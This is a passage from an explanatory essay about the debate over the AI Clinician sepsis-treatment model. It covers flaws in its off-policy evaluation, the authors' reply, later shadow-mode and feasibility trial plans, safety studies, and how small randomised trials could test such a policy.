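The AI Clinician paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients tend to get larger doses and are more likely to die, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to be right.

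They also found that the recommendations were unstable. When they sorted the same patients into 100 states from a different random starting point, the resulting policy agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. This check could raise doubts about a policy before anyone estimated its value.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the AI Clinician's published results contained the same anomaly. In most of the 500 models, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Their explanation is that the doctors' score includes patients who died despite good care, while a policy that would have treated those patients differently is not penalized for their deaths. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021)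 gives much the same explanation and deliberately avoids statistical off-policy evaluation.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both drugs. Its estimated value was about 40, compared with 15 to 20 for the doctors. Yet for one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

### The reply

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the score for giving no drugs reflects only the healthiest patients. They argued that this did not explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used different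 patients and a different model, and had drawn conclusions from a single patient.

That last objection is fair. Jeter and colleagues' version doesn't show what the original would have recommended. They also suggest that the system learned to avoid treating very sick patients because of the weighting, but the researchers used the weighting only to evaluate the 500 policies and pick one.

The reply is less convincing on the main point. Showing that a policy differs from "no drugs" doesn't rule out the possibility that the patients whose treatment matches it are unusually healthy, since this can happen even when the policy gives plenty of drugs. The 5% figure also leaves 237 states in which doctors rarely or never chose the recommended action. Where they chose it 5% of the time, only one patient in 8,000 would match the policy for three such decisions in a row.

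The reply adds that simulated patients in the model had a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. But those simulations followed the doctors' policy, for which records are plentiful, so they provide little evidence of how accurate the model is for the AI Clinician's recommendations. Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for patients, and Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective tests, which follow new patients from the time the system is in use.

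### Tests since 2019

The next step was a test in "shadow mode", where the system makes recommendations that the doctors on duty don't see. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes this study, which involved two groups of British hospitals and received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. Shadow mode can reveal missing data and strange recommendations, but it can't show how patients would have fared under recommended treatments they didn't receive.

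MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a plan to run the AI Clinician at the bedside in four intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants. Doctors would record whether they agreed with each dose it suggested and whether the suggestion changed their prescription. The study was meant to test feasibility before a large randomised trial. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the trial registration retrieved in June 2026, lists the status as unknown and the last update as February 2023. As of December 2026, no trial seems to have reported whether patients live longer when doctors follow the system.

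Other researchers have assessed safety without using patients' outcomes. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician against four defined clinical hazards. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* put doctors in a simulated intensive care unit and gave them safe and unsafe advice. An independent panel of specialists confirmed which advice was unsafe, but the researchers acknowledge that an unusual dose might sometimes be better for a particular patient. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* also used expert ratings to judge physicians' choices. Such studies can identify advice that experts consider dangerous, but they can't show that an unfamiliar treatment works.

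Trials of vasopressors provide some indirect evidence. In the 128 hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the AI Clinician would have raised this to 30% while giving less fluid on average. According to *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a systematic review, starting vasopressors before completing fluid treatment didn't improve survival in two large randomised trials. Observational studies had produced conflicting results, probably partly because of confounding. The trials make it harder to believe that the AI Clinician would halve deaths, but they don't rule out a benefit from a policy that tailors doses to each patient, because they applied one strategy to everyone.

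### What a small trial adds

A trial produces outcomes for actions that doctors would not have chosen, and for the states those actions lead to. Assigning patients at random also removes confounding, including confounding by factors that nobody recorded.

Monitoring a trial limits the harm it can do. Suppose the hospital where all four patients given treatment B recovered now gives it to up to 20 more, but stops as soon as seven have failed to recover, because B can then no longer match treatment A's 70% recovery rate among the 20. If B really cures half of patients, the trial has a 94% chance of stopping this way. It will treat about 14 patients on average, and about three fewer of them will recover than would have with A. If B really cures 80%, the trial has a 9% chance of stopping by mistake.

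Small trials are best suited to testing policies with large predicted improvements. If the AI Clinician halved the death rate from 16.4% to 8.2%, a randomised trial with about 250 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the same chance of detecting a reduction of 2 percentage points, the trial would need about 5,000 patients in each group.
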